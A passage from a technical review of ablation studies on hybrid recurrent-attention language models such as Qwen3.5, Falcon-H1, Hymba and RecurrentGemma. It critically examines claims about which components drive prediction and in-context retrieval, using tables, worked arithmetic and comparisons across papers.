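| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Multiple of intact perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, intact | 2.03 | 7.6 | 1 | – |
| Qwen without linear attention | 12.50 | 268,337 | 35,200 | 10.47 |
| Qwen without softmax attention | 6.44 | 625 | 82 | 4.41 |
| Falcon, intact | 1.73 | 5.6 | 1 | – |
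| Falcon without Mamba-2 | 5.69 | 295 | 53 | 3.96 |
| Falcon without attention | 2.88 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 1.15 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the perplexity multiples exaggerate the difference between components. Removing linear attention from Qwen multiplies perplexity by 35,200, while removing softmax attention multiplies it by 82. The first multiple is more than 400 times the second, but the loss rises only 2.4 times as much. In Falcon, removing Mamba-2 raises the loss 3.4 times as much as removing attention. The imbalance measured by loss is therefore greater in Falcon, even though Qwen has the larger perplexity multiple.

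Qwen's comparison also removes 18 linear layers but only six attention layers. Dividing the rise in loss by the number of layers reverses the ranking:

$$\frac{10.47}{18} \approx 0.58 \text{ per linear layer}, \qquad \frac{4.41}{6} \approx 0.74 \text{ per attention layer}$$

These averages don't establish that an attention layer matters more, because the effects of removing layers aren't additive. For example, once removing one layer has wrecked the model, removing others does little more damage.

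The 35,200-fold increase in perplexity from removing all 18 linear layers may be due much more to layer 0 than to the linear layers as a group. Removing a random set of six layers that included layer 0 raised perplexity to 204,370. This corresponds to a loss of 12.23, which is 10.20 above the intact model and 97% of the increase in loss from removing all 18.

A perplexity of 268,337 is also about the level of uniform guessing, so the model without linear layers has lost essentially all ability to predict text. This shows that the removed layers included something essential, but it is little evidence of what each layer contributed.

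### Why the first layer complicates the comparison

*TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) lists the attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23, counting from 0. The first three layers therefore use linear attention, the model's recurrent component. Removing all linear attention deletes these layers, which stay intact when all attention is removed.

Models without any recurrence also depend on their first layer. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) lists layer 0 among the most important layers in ablations of five Transformers, including Llama-3.1-70B, and three pure Mamba models. Some of the damage in Qwen therefore probably comes from the layer's position, regardless of which mixer it contains. The first layer turns the raw token vectors into a form that every later layer relies on, and in Qwen3.5-9B a linear map applied to each token separately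 could replace much of what the first three layers did.

There is also some evidence that hybrids work better when the first layer is recurrent. In *Samba*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small Mamba models in which full attention replaced the mixer in one of 12 blocks. Perplexity was 10.10 with attention in the sixth block, 10.29 in the last and 10.89 in the first. A recurrent layer at the start thus seems to do something that attention does less well. Mamba's short convolution may be responsible, because it mixes neighbouring tokens. If so, the recurrent state could matter less than the ablation suggests.

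### Falcon's cleaner comparison

Falcon avoids several of these problems. Each of its 36 blocks contains both an attention branch and a Mamba-2 branch, so the two ablations affect the same number of blocks at the same depths, and both leave the feed-forward networks in place. The larger rise in loss without Mamba-2 is therefore better evidence for an imbalance than Qwen's result.

The branches differ in size, however. According to *Falcon-H1* (2025), the model family's technical report, each block of the 0.5B model has 8 attention heads and 24 Mamba-2 heads, all 64 numbers wide. The Mamba-2 branch is therefore three times as wide:

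$$8 \times 64 = 512 \quad\text{against}\quad 24 \times 64 = 1{,}536$$

Based on the published dimensions, the Mamba-2 branch has about 5.0 million weights per block and the attention branch about 1.3 million, a ratio of 3.8. The rise in loss differs by a factor of 3.4, so size alone could account for most of the gap. This doesn't prove that the branches are equally useful for their size, because damage need not grow in proportion to size. "Backbone" is reasonable if it means that the larger part of the model contributes more to its performance, but the result doesn't show that recurrence is inherently more important than attention.

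Zeroing the Mamba-2 branch removes its memory, but also its short convolution, its direct connection from input to output, and a gate. The gate is computed from the current token and multiplies the branch's output, much as in a gated feed-forward network. Losing these other functions could explain part of the 53-fold rise in perplexity.

### Which parts of Falcon matter for which tasks

Borobia and colleagues also removed one branch from a third of Falcon's blocks at a time. They based the resulting GSM8K scores on only 50 arithmetic problems, compared with 100 for the intact model.

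| Removed from 12 blocks | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 40 |
| Mamba-2, early | 25.5 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 2 |
| Mamba-2, middle | 45.4 | 59.2 | 45.7 | 28 |
| Mamba-2, late | 53.8 | 67.6 | 48.5 | 16 |
| Attention, early | 27.8 | 24.4 | 44.2 | 4 |
| Attention, middle | 44.1 | 55.5 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Attention, late | 55.3 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 26 |

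Both branches matter most in the early blocks. Removing early attention lowers MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores about as much as removing early Mamba-2, even though the attention branch is smaller. But on HellaSwag, the model keeps most of its ability without early attention and almost none without early Mamba-2.

In the middle blocks, removing either branch leaves MMLU at about 45%, but arithmetic accuracy is 28% without Mamba-2 and zero without attention. Even with only 50 problems, 14 correct answers against none is unlikely to be chance. Borobia and colleagues suggest that attention in these blocks is critical for chains of mathematical reasoning. It could also be critical for a simpler step that the reasoning needs, such as looking up numbers in the problem.

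Removing one component from one layer at a time again did more damage in early layers than in late ones, typically two to five times as much. In Falcon, removing either branch from a single late block had almost no effect, but removing Mamba-2 from all 12 late blocks at once more than halved the arithmetic score.

### What the random controls can support

On the benchmarks, random removal did about as much damage as targeted removal, both for Qwen's 18 linear layers and in the other comparisons. Qwen's average accuracy was 21.0% without its six attention layers and 20.6% without six random ones. Falcon scored 19.8% without Mamba-2 and 20.3% with the corresponding random removal. In the March version, Borobia and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on how many layers they remove. But all these scores are close to what guessing would give, so they can't show whether the kind of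 layer matters.

Perplexity is more informative, but the set with layer 0 dominates the average for six random layers. Averaging losses instead of perplexities gives that set less influence beside the other four, which averaged about 350:

$$\frac{\ln 204{,}370 + 4 \ln 350}{5} \approx 7.13$$

This is the highest average loss consistent with the reported figures, because the average for the four ordinary sets would be lower if their perplexities differed. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,250, which is twice the attention figure rather than 66 times it. The published ratio therefore mostly reflects how Borobia and colleagues averaged the trials, not how redundant attention is.

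The four ordinary sets point slightly the other way. They were drawn from 17 linear and six attention layers, so they probably consisted mostly of linear layers, and they did less damage on average than the six attention layers. Outside layer 0, an attention layer may therefore matter more than a typical linear one, though four random sets are too few to settle this.

### Are hybrids more resilient than Transformers?

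Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary 24-layer Transformer, to test whether these patterns were specific to hybrids. The figures are multiples of each model's perplexity when intact.

| Random layers removed | Qwen3.5-0.8B (hybrid) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (Transformer) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 24 | 5,401 | 640,763 | 119 |
| 18 of 24 | 229,517 | 4,700,430 | 20 |

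They conclude that hybrids are inherently resilient, because when one layer fails, the other kind of mixer in neighbouring layers can partly compensate. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The hybrid's average for six layers again depends on the one set that includes layer 0. Without that set, the hybrid's perplexity would rise only about 46-fold on average, so a different random draw of layers could change the comparison enormously. The Transformer's average could be just as sensitive to which layers were drawn.

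A 640,763-fold increase also makes the Transformer worse than uniform guessing, and a factor of 119 between two broken models may have little to do with how well either would perform after modest damage. The two models also differ in generation, size and training. Even if the hybrid is more robust, any of these differences could be the reason.

### The June revision and a later retelling

Borobia and colleagues revised the study in June 2026 and retitled it *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. In the March version, they presented the high variance of the random trials as further evidence that early layers are important, but in the revision they treated it as a reason for caution.

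The layer-by-layer results changed too. In March, layer 0 had the largest drop of any single layer in Qwen, but in the revision attention layer 15 has the largest and layer 0 the second largest. This doesn't overturn the finding that both components matter, but it fits poorly with the idea that the model relies mostly on early recurrent layers, since layer 15 is an attention layer in the second half of the model.

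Verma (2026) repeats the figure in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writing that removing Qwen3.5's linear layers raises perplexity more than 35,000-fold, compared with about 82-fold for removing attention, and calling the linear layers the backbone. Verma doesn't mention that the test used a 0.8-billion-parameter model, that it removed feed-forward networks as well, or that layer 0 may explain much of the damage. The chapter credits its ablation figures to Kimi Linear and Qwen but advises readers to check them against the primary sources.

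### Ablations by model developers

NVIDIA's Hymba is a parallel hybrid like Falcon, but it rescales the outputs of its attention and Mamba branches before averaging them. In *Hymba*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed one branch from one layer at a time by setting its scale to zero, then measured accuracy on 1,000 HellaSwag questions. On average, removing an attention branch lowered accuracy by 0.24 points and removing a Mamba branch lowered it by 1.1 points. Removing the first layer's Mamba branch lowered accuracy to the level of random guessing.

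That first layer probably accounts for most of the difference. Hymba-1.5B has 32 layers and scores 53.55% on HellaSwag, so a fall to 25% in one layer adds about 0.9 points to the average over all layers:

$$\frac{53.55 - 25}{32} \approx 0.89$$

If the reported average comes from this model, removing one of the other 31 Mamba branches lowers the score by only about 0.2 points on average, about the same as removing an attention branch. Yet the attention branches have only about a fifth as many parameters. Beyond the first layer, Hymba therefore provides little evidence that recurrence matters more than attention. However, removing a branch from one layer at a time can understate the importance of both types, because the remaining layers may compensate.

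*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes a further test of Hymba-1.5B that replaces a branch's output with its average instead of zero. On questions that rely on stored knowledge, replacing the first Mamba branch always hurt performance the most, so its importance is not just a side effect of feeding zeros to later layers. Results were less consistent on tasks that require understanding context, but attention seemed to matter more.

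Evidence from larger models is less direct. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H puts attention, Mamba-2 and feed-forward networks in separate layers, so each can be removed on its own. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) removed each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. The most important layers were near the start and end. The first attention layer was among the least important, but the other attention layers mattered more than their neighbours. In the middle of the network, feed-forward layers mattered more than the adjacent Mamba layers. This is another reason not to attribute all the damage from skipping Qwen's layers to the loss of linear attention.

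The 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model has only 10 attention layers, but *Nemotron-H* (2025) ranks some of them, especially the seventh, among the model's least important layers. Shrinking the model by removing Mamba heads or making them narrower severely reduced accuracy. This is evidence that a large hybrid uses its recurrent layers. But layers were ranked one at a time, and the pruning removed only part of the Mamba component, so these results can't show how the model would perform with no attention layers or no Mamba layers.

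Borobia and colleagues' result has some support at a larger scale. Lee and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5 depended more on its recurrent layers than on attention for text from books, though not for recall.

### Training without one component

Developers can train several versions of a model from scratch to find out how much a component improves the architecture, not just how much a finished model relies on it.

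The small parallel hybrid that Koutsiaris trained looks as if it bypasses attention, because perplexity was clearly worse without the recurrent branch but not without attention. But the attention-only version also did worse than a smaller ordinary Transformer, so its poor score may reflect a weak attention branch or feed-forward design. A standard feed-forward network improved the hybrid's perplexity from 240 to 231, but Koutsiaris didn't train single-component versions with that network. The recurrent branch is also a custom design, so the result may not apply to Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet.

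Hymba's developers made a better-matched comparison with models of about 300 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Version | General tasks | Recall tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba only | 42.98 | 19.23 |
| Attention only | 44.08 | 39.98 |
| Both, with 16 attention heads | 45.08 | 56.46 |

The hybrid did better than either component alone, with by far the largest gain on recall. This is limited evidence that recurrence greatly improves recall, because the recall score averages only two tests, and Dong and colleagues' detailed results for the finished Hymba design show a large gain over attention alone on just one of them. On SQuAD-C, which asks the model to complete an answer from a passage, Hymba scored 45.24% and the attention-only model 22.10%. On SWDE, which asks it to extract facts from web pages, Hymba scored 58.33% and the attention-only model 57.86%.

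Ren and colleagues trained a wider set of alternatives to Samba, a sequential hybrid of Mamba and sliding-window attention with a 2,048-token window. In one, they replaced every Mamba layer with an extra feed-forward layer and kept the total size about the same. The table gives perplexity on 4,096-token texts. The smaller models have about 400 to 440 million parameters.

| Version | Smaller models, 20 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
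|---|---|---|
| Samba | 10.06 | 7.32 |
| Feed-forward layers instead of Mamba | 10.95 | 7.81 |
| Sliding-window attention only | 11.12 | 7.60 |
| Mamba only | 10.70 | 7.47 |

Replacing Mamba before training raises perplexity by 9% in the smaller model and 7% in the larger one. Both increases exceed the roughly 0.3% fluctuation that Ren and colleagues report, though they are tiny beside the 35,200-fold increase in Qwen. The architectures differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they illustrate how a finished model can depend on a component far more than including that component improved it.

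Both components still help Samba. Its perplexity is 8% lower than that of the best version without recurrence in the smaller models, and 4% lower at 1.3 billion parameters. Compared with Mamba alone, its perplexity is 6% lower in the smaller models and 2% lower at 1.3 billion. As in Borobia and colleagues' ablations, recurrence contributes somewhat more to ordinary prediction than attention does, but in Samba the two contributions are similar in size.

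## Is retrieval from the context left entirely to attention?

Samba benefits from both of its components in ordinary prediction, but a hybrid could still depend on only one of them for particular tasks. Retrieval seems the most likely task for attention to do alone. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), pure state space models struggled with MMLU and with looking up numbers in a phone book, which was the reason for adding a few attention layers. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, claim "complete functional segregation", in which retrieval depends exclusively on attention. There is good evidence that attention does the lookup in most of the hybrids tested, but it doesn't show that the recurrent layers contribute nothing.

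### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must answer a question using one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack). *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) credits the test to Kamradt (2023). Researchers vary the length of the text and the position of the needle to see where retrieval fails.

Michalak and Abreu hid a needle, a sentence that recommends eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, in essays by Paul Graham. They tested ten text lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, with the needle at ten depths in each. An answer earned up to 3 points for key phrases, 4 for the whole sentence with its grammar corrected, and 5 for an exact copy. Their "accuracy" is the average score as a percentage of 5, so a model that finds every key phrase but never copies the sentence exactly can score 60%. All 100 prompts contain the same needle,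 so the results are less general than a reader might expect from 100 prompts.

### Removing heads by entropy

The three tested models are native hybrids. RecurrentGemma-2B and RecurrentGemma-9B have two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and their attention covers only the most recent 2,048 tokens. Jamba-Mini-1.6, with 51 billion parameters, has full attention in 4 of its 32 layers.

To decide which attention heads to keep, Michalak and Abreu measured how widely each one spreads its attention:

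$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the weight the head gives to token $t$. A head that puts all its weight on one token has entropy 0, while one that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has entropy 10. They kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of the others to zero. Low entropy is a rough guide to which heads retrieve, because a head that always attends to a sink token also has low entropy.

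Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer. RecurrentGemma-9B failed completely with 2 of 16, and RecurrentGemma-2B collapsed with 1 of 10. Without any attention, all three models scored zero.

The main version of this test turned the heads off only while the model generated its answer. The recurrent layers had therefore processed the needle with attention working normally, and their states should have been intact when the answer began. This makes the zero result more informative than it would have been with attention off throughout.

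Michalak and Abreu also tried to help the recurrent layers by giving the context and question twice, a method called Just Read Twice. A recurrent layer has to select what to store before it processes the question, so a second reading could let it store the relevant part. The method did not restore retrieval in any of the three models. But these hybrids had attention throughout training and may never have learned to use a second reading.

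### Why MMLU falls more than GLUE

If attention specializes in retrieval, removing it should do less damage to tasks that don't need retrieval. Michalak and Abreu tested this in Jamba with MMLU and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging sentiment. This time they removed the heads while the model read the prompt, because both benchmarks involve scoring the answer options rather than generating text.

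| Attention heads kept per layer | Change in GLUE score | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | −9.1 | −6 |
| None | −6.6 | about −42 |

The MMLU loss is large, and five heads per layer prevent most of it. (The paper also states that the model with five heads preserves 84% of its MMLU performance. A six-point loss would then imply an intact score of about 38%, which could not fall by 42 points.)

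The small GLUE loss is weaker evidence that general language ability survives. Most GLUE tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can score about half by guessing, and Jamba's score may not have been far above that to begin with. Oddly, keeping five heads did more harm than keeping none. Michalak and Abreu suggest that their method sometimes keeps the wrong heads, which then pass misleading information to the rest of the model.

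### Hiding the needle from attention

In a more selective experiment, Michalak and Abreu kept every head of RecurrentGemma-2B and changed only the attention weights. They let the model attend to everything except the needle, only to the needle, or to nothing. In another version, they gave every needle token the same average weight. They made these changes separately for reading the prompt and for generating the answer.

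| Attention while reading | Attention while answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 50.3% |
| Normal | Needle hidden | 3.7% |
| Normal | Needle only | 85.7% |
| Normal | Needle only, equal weights | 3.7% |
| Needle hidden | Normal | 63.0% |
| Needle only | Normal | 70.6% |
| None | Normal | 68.8% |
| None | Needle only | 17.0% |

The paper's best evidence that attention retrieves the needle comes from hiding it from attention while the model answers. This disturbs the model much less than removing attention, because every other token keeps its weight and the recurrent layers have read the needle normally. The score still falls almost to zero, so the recurrent state either did not hold the needle or held it in a form the model could not use.

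Making the attention weights equal harms retrieval as much as hiding the needle does. Michalak and Abreu found that, at the start of the answer, attention peaked on the exact token the model had to produce next. Averaging the weights removes that peak, so attention still covers the needle but no longer singles out which of its words comes next.

It is less clear why some changes improved the score. Showing the model only the needle while it answers can explain the 85.7%, because the experimenters have already done part of the retrieval by removing everything that competes with the right sentence. The window doesn't fully explain the low starting score of 50.3%. If the ten text lengths were evenly spaced, about four-fifths of the needles lay within the latest 2,048 tokens.

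The improvements from changing attention during reading are harder to explain. Attention may normally mix material from the surrounding essay into the needle's stored keys and values, and blocking it may reduce this mixing. The scoring could also exaggerate the gain if these changes made the model more likely to copy the sentence exactly instead of paraphrasing it.

Whatever the reason, the 68.8% conflicts with part of the paper's account. RecurrentGemma-2B fell to about 20% when even a few heads were missing during both reading and answering. Michalak and Abreu attribute this to faulty keys and values stored during reading. But the model did better than normal with keys and values it had computed without any attention, so faulty storage can't be the whole explanation.

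### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Studying individual heads helps explain why MMLU depends so heavily on attention. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) describe a two-step mechanism called gather-and-aggregate. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the central node of a wireless network, where the correct option is "B. Access Point". The model has to know the answer and also find the letter that goes with it.

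1. A *gather head* collects the content of each option at the option's last token, usually the line break. The vector there now represents both the letter B and the words "Access Point".
2. An *aggregate head* in a later layer looks back from the end of the prompt at these line breaks. It gives most weight to the one that holds the right answer and brings its content forward, so the model can output "B".

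To find these heads in the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end. Scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell steadily, while MMLU hardly changed until they removed layer 17 (counting from 0). They therefore kept layers 0 to 17 and disabled every head except one in layers 16 and 17.

| Gather head, layer 16 | Aggregate head, layer 17 | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
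|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| off | on | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| on | off | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Disabling a single head lowers the MMLU score from 66% to chance level, but only in the pruned model, where no other head in those two layers could take over. Bick and colleagues tested the same heads in the complete model by asking it for a value from a dictionary of 20 key-value pairs. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

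The pruned model's stable knowledge scores are also limited evidence that the heads specialize in retrieval. Guessing would average about 33% on these six tests, so a model scoring 39% has little knowledge to lose. The complete model provides better evidence. Disabling 20 of its retrieval heads lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, but its average on the knowledge tests fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

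Recurrent models without any attention can also learn to retrieve using the same two steps, though less well. Their heads spread over neighbouring tokens instead of picking out one, so the models need more of them for the same job. In the pruned models, Llama needed only one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama, needed two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86%.

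### Aggregation in Zamba2

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, and it reuses just two sets of attention weights at several depths. In nine attention heads that seemed especially important for MMLU, Bick and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to earlier positions. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

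This intervention disrupts the model much less than switching off attention, because everything before the last position stays the same, including what the recurrent layers read and store. The result is therefore good evidence that Zamba2 relies on attention for the aggregate step, and that its recurrent layers can't immediately do that step instead.

Bick and colleagues also disabled larger numbers of retrieval heads in several models. The table includes GSM8K and SWDE, the web-page test.

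| Model | Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Transformer) | 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 90.8 | 68.5 |
| | 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 74.0 | 64.4 |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 0 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 91.7 | 70.6 |
| | 30 | 54.0 | 18.4 | 43.7 | 67.3 |
| | 60 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 39.6 | 66.5 |
| Llamba-8B (recurrent) | 0 | 60.7 | – | 20.0 | 69.1 |
| | 30 | 58.1 | – | 18.1 | 68.2 |

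Zamba2 behaves more like the Transformer than the recurrent model. Its retrieval scores drop sharply while its knowledge scores barely change. In Llamba, retrieval is spread over so many weak heads that removing 30 of them makes little difference.

With 60 attention heads disabled, Zamba2 still extracts 39.6% of the facts in SWDE. The remaining attention heads or the recurrent layers may be responsible, but the experiment can't show which, because Bick and colleagues disabled only attention heads in Zamba2. The experiment also tests aggregation more directly than gathering, which Zamba2 could still do partly in its recurrent layers.

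*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) tested both kinds of head in a converted hybrid that keeps only 20 of the original Transformer's attention heads. When heads were removed individually, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Retrieval in that model therefore relies mainly, but not entirely, on attention.

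### Attention amnesia

If only a few attention layers handle retrieval, damage to them could be hard for other layers to make up for. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found such damage after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, which developers use to improve a model's mathematics. They fine-tuned two kinds of converted hybrid, HypeNet and Jet-Nemotron, for only 100 training steps on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

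The fine-tuning raised HypeNet-9B's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 15.3% to 62.3%. But the model's accuracy on one needle test fell from 67.2% to 9.4% at 256,000 tokens. On the same test at 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 89.0%, so the fine-tuning had not damaged retrieval in general. On the easiest needle test, HypeNet-9B still scored 100% at every length.

Zhou and colleagues trace the loss to the queries and keys, which determine where a head looks. In written-out reasoning, each step mostly follows from the one just before it, so training may adjust them mainly for short distances. Treating reasoning as a chain in which each state depends only on the previous one, they derive a limit on the average training signal $g$ for two tokens at distance $\tau$:

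$$g(\tau) \le C' e^{-\tau/W}$$

$C'$ is a constant, and $W$ sets how quickly the signal fades. If $W$ were 100 tokens, for example, the limit at a distance of 1,000 tokens would be about 0.005% of its value at distance zero.

The formula alone can't explain why reasoning data harm recall because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the same argument applies to ordinary text. Their comparison with Tulu-3, an instruction-following dataset without long reasoning, is more convincing. Fine-tuning on Tulu-3 did not damage recall, and it raised HypeNet-9B's accuracy on the hardest needle test at 256,000 tokens from 52.0% to 86.8%.

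The proposed repair, QK-Restore, needs no training. It copies the query and key weights from before the fine-tuning back into the attention layers and leaves everything else unchanged. In the hybrids, Zhou and colleagues restored these weights in every softmax attention layer that the conversion had kept, so they did not have to search for the retrieval layers.

They did search for the layers most important for retrieval in ordinary Transformers, which they tested for comparison. They set the query and key weights of one layer at a time to zero, so that the layer attended equally to all tokens, and measured how much accuracy fell on three retrieval benchmarks. They then restored the quarter of the layers where this had reduced accuracy most.

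The table shows accuracy on the two harder needle tests.

| Model | Test and length | Before fine-tuning | After | Weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B | hardest, 128,000 | 30.4 | 7.6 | 30.8 |
| HypeNet-5B | hardest, 256,000 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-9B | hardest, 256,000 | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| HypeNet-9B | middle, 256,000 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | middle, 32,000 | 95.6 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
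| Jet-Nemotron-2B | middle, 256,000 | 22.2 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B (Transformer) | hardest, 64,000 | 81.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The repair works fully in some cases and has little or no effect in others. It lowers mathematics performance only slightly, with HypeNet-9B falling from 62.3% to 59.3% on GSM8K. Restoring HypeNet-2B's value weights instead brought it to only 15.2% on the test where restoring its query and key weights brought it to 30.8%. This supports the idea that changes in which tokens the heads attend to caused much of the damage.

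Mistral-7B has softmax attention in every layer, yet it lost almost all its long-range recall, and restoring weights barely helped. Two Qwen2.5 Transformers lost much less. Having few attention layers may make this kind of damage more likely, but the damage can also occur in a model with attention in every layer.

### Why the recurrent layers did not make up the loss

HypeNet's recurrent layers evidently kept no usable copy of the harder needles at 256,000 tokens, since accuracy fell to 9.4%. This fits the other evidence that converted hybrids make little use of recurrence for long-range recall. It is weaker evidence about what recurrent layers could learn, because the fine-tuning did not train them to compensate. The training sequences were much shorter than the test texts, and the training rewarded predicting the next step of a solution, not recalling a distant detail.

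Changes to the recurrent layers may also have caused some of the damage. Fine-tuning altered these layers too, and QK-Restore does not reverse that. The restored query and key weights therefore receive vectors from altered layers, which could explain why the repair is often incomplete. Zhou and colleagues call the softmax layers the "sole locus" of long-range recall, but they assume this in their derivation and never test it. They could test it by restoring the recurrent layers separately and measuring how much recall returns.

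### Necessary does not mean sufficient

The claim of complete segregation has a similar gap. Suppose retrieval requires a recurrent layer to prepare the information and an attention layer to then look it up. If each step works 90% of the time, retrieval succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Without attention, it succeeds in 0.9 × 0 = 0%, as it would if the recurrent layer played no part. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to remove the recurrent layers and leave attention in place, which Michalak and Abreu did not do.

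Removing attention also changes the input to most of the recurrent layers. In RecurrentGemma-2B, 16 of the 18 recurrent layers come after the first attention layer, as do 25 of the 28 in Jamba-Mini-1.6. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that every later activation becomes "imperfect", but treat the failure as strong evidence that only attention can retrieve. Some outputs suggest that the damage extends well beyond retrieval. With attention off during both reading and answering, RecurrentGemma-2B responded to the question about San Francisco by repeating "I am a programmer". A model this impaired might fail to report a needle even if its recurrent state contained it.

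Lee and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3.5-4B avoids much of this problem because it blocked only the flow of information from the context to the question. The recurrent route was a poor substitute for attention, but using both raised accuracy by 10 points over attention alone. If the two components were completely segregated, adding the recurrent route should not have improved accuracy.

RecurrentGemma's 68.8% score with attention turned off during reading also suggests that recurrence contributes to retrieval. To copy a sentence word by word, a model typically finds the earlier occurrence of the word it has just produced and copies the word that followed. The stored key for each word must then contain information about the word before it. With attention off, only the recurrent layers could have carried that information forward. This is an inference, because the model might have used the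 words' positions instead.

Researchers may also understand only part of how RecurrentGemma-2B retrieves items. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorts models' answers by three known ways of retrieving an item. Nearly half the answers from RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite 4.0-H 1B, another hybrid, fit none of the three, and the study does not establish the cause.

### Induction heads in Jamba

Attention heads that copy in this way are called induction heads. *Jamba* (2024), from the developers of Jamba-Mini-1.6's model family, reports signs of them. It compares 1.3-billion-parameter models on IMDB, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative after seeing labelled examples. The Transformer scored 84.1%, pure Mamba 48.8% and the hybrid 90.9%. Pure Mamba often ignored the required labels and wrote answers such as "Very Good" or "3/10".

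In the hybrid, the developers found 12 heads, spread over all three attention layers, that attended from the end of the prompt to the labels in the examples. They present this as "anecdotal evidence" of induction. They did not disable the heads, so the attention patterns don't show that the model needed them. They also only conjecture that Mamba failed because learning from examples is difficult for it without attention, and they note that Mamba can learn to copy when trained specifically for it.

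A later result in the same paper fits poorly with a strict separation. Transformers usually need an explicit signal of token order, but Jamba performed about as well without one. The developers presume that the Mamba layers before each attention layer supply this information. If they are right, attention in Jamba uses position information from the recurrent layers to do the lookup. They did not test this, though, and they mention earlier evidence that Transformers can also work without an explicit signal.

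### Recurrent layers can retrieve in some hybrids

Samba is a more direct counterexample. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter version for 500 steps to find a passkey in texts of about 4,000 tokens. It then found passkeys almost perfectly in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, while a model with only sliding-window attention stayed at around 30% accuracy after the same training.

Samba's 12 attention layers, each with a 2,048-token window, can relay information over at most 24,576 tokens. Information about passkeys retrieved from further back must therefore have travelled through the Mamba layers for at least part of the way. Attention may also have helped to store the passkey or read it out.

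This ability was narrow and depended on training. Before fine-tuning, Samba did no better than the attention-only model. After learning to find passkeys, it still could not retrieve phone numbers from outside its attention window. The recurrent layers learned one kind of retrieval when the answer lay outside that window.

A hybrid may be unable to retrieve from its context without its recurrent layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* tested this by removing recurrent layers from hybrids in the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H families, an ablation missing from the case for segregation. Removing only the first recurrent layer reduced retrieval accuracy to 5% or less in every model studied, even though all the softmax attention layers were intact. The study also found that later recurrent layers build the query that attention uses for the lookup.

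## What do recurrent layers contribute when attention does the lookup?

*Who Asks, Who Answers* traces how recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H build the query for attention's lookup. Other studies from 2026 find that recurrent layers also help prepare the keys that the query must match, carry intermediate results between attention layers, and strongly influence which language a model answers in.

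### Tracing one lookup through Qwen3.5-9B

Each prompt lists eight key-value pairs of words, such as "mango=wood" and "cherry=steel", and asks for the value of one key. It also gives the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". The researchers wrote 100 prompts in this format and 100 in each of two variants, one with the pairs as bullet points and one with the value before the key.

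Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers in eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. To find where the lookup happens, the researchers cut the model off after each layer in turn and read a prediction from what remained. Retrieval stayed at the level of guessing until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer, when it jumped to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model. Scores on knowledge tests rose gradually. With 24 layers, the model had 94% of its retrieval ability but only 47% of its performance on those tests.

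The paper divides the lookup into three steps:

1. Layers 0 to 2, the *Encode* block, pass on the identity of each token in a form that later layers can use.
2. Layers 16 to 18, the *Address* block, produce a vector at the last token that specifies the key in question, here "mango".
3. Layer 19, the *reader*, turns that vector into a query, finds the matching entry and brings forward its value, "wood".

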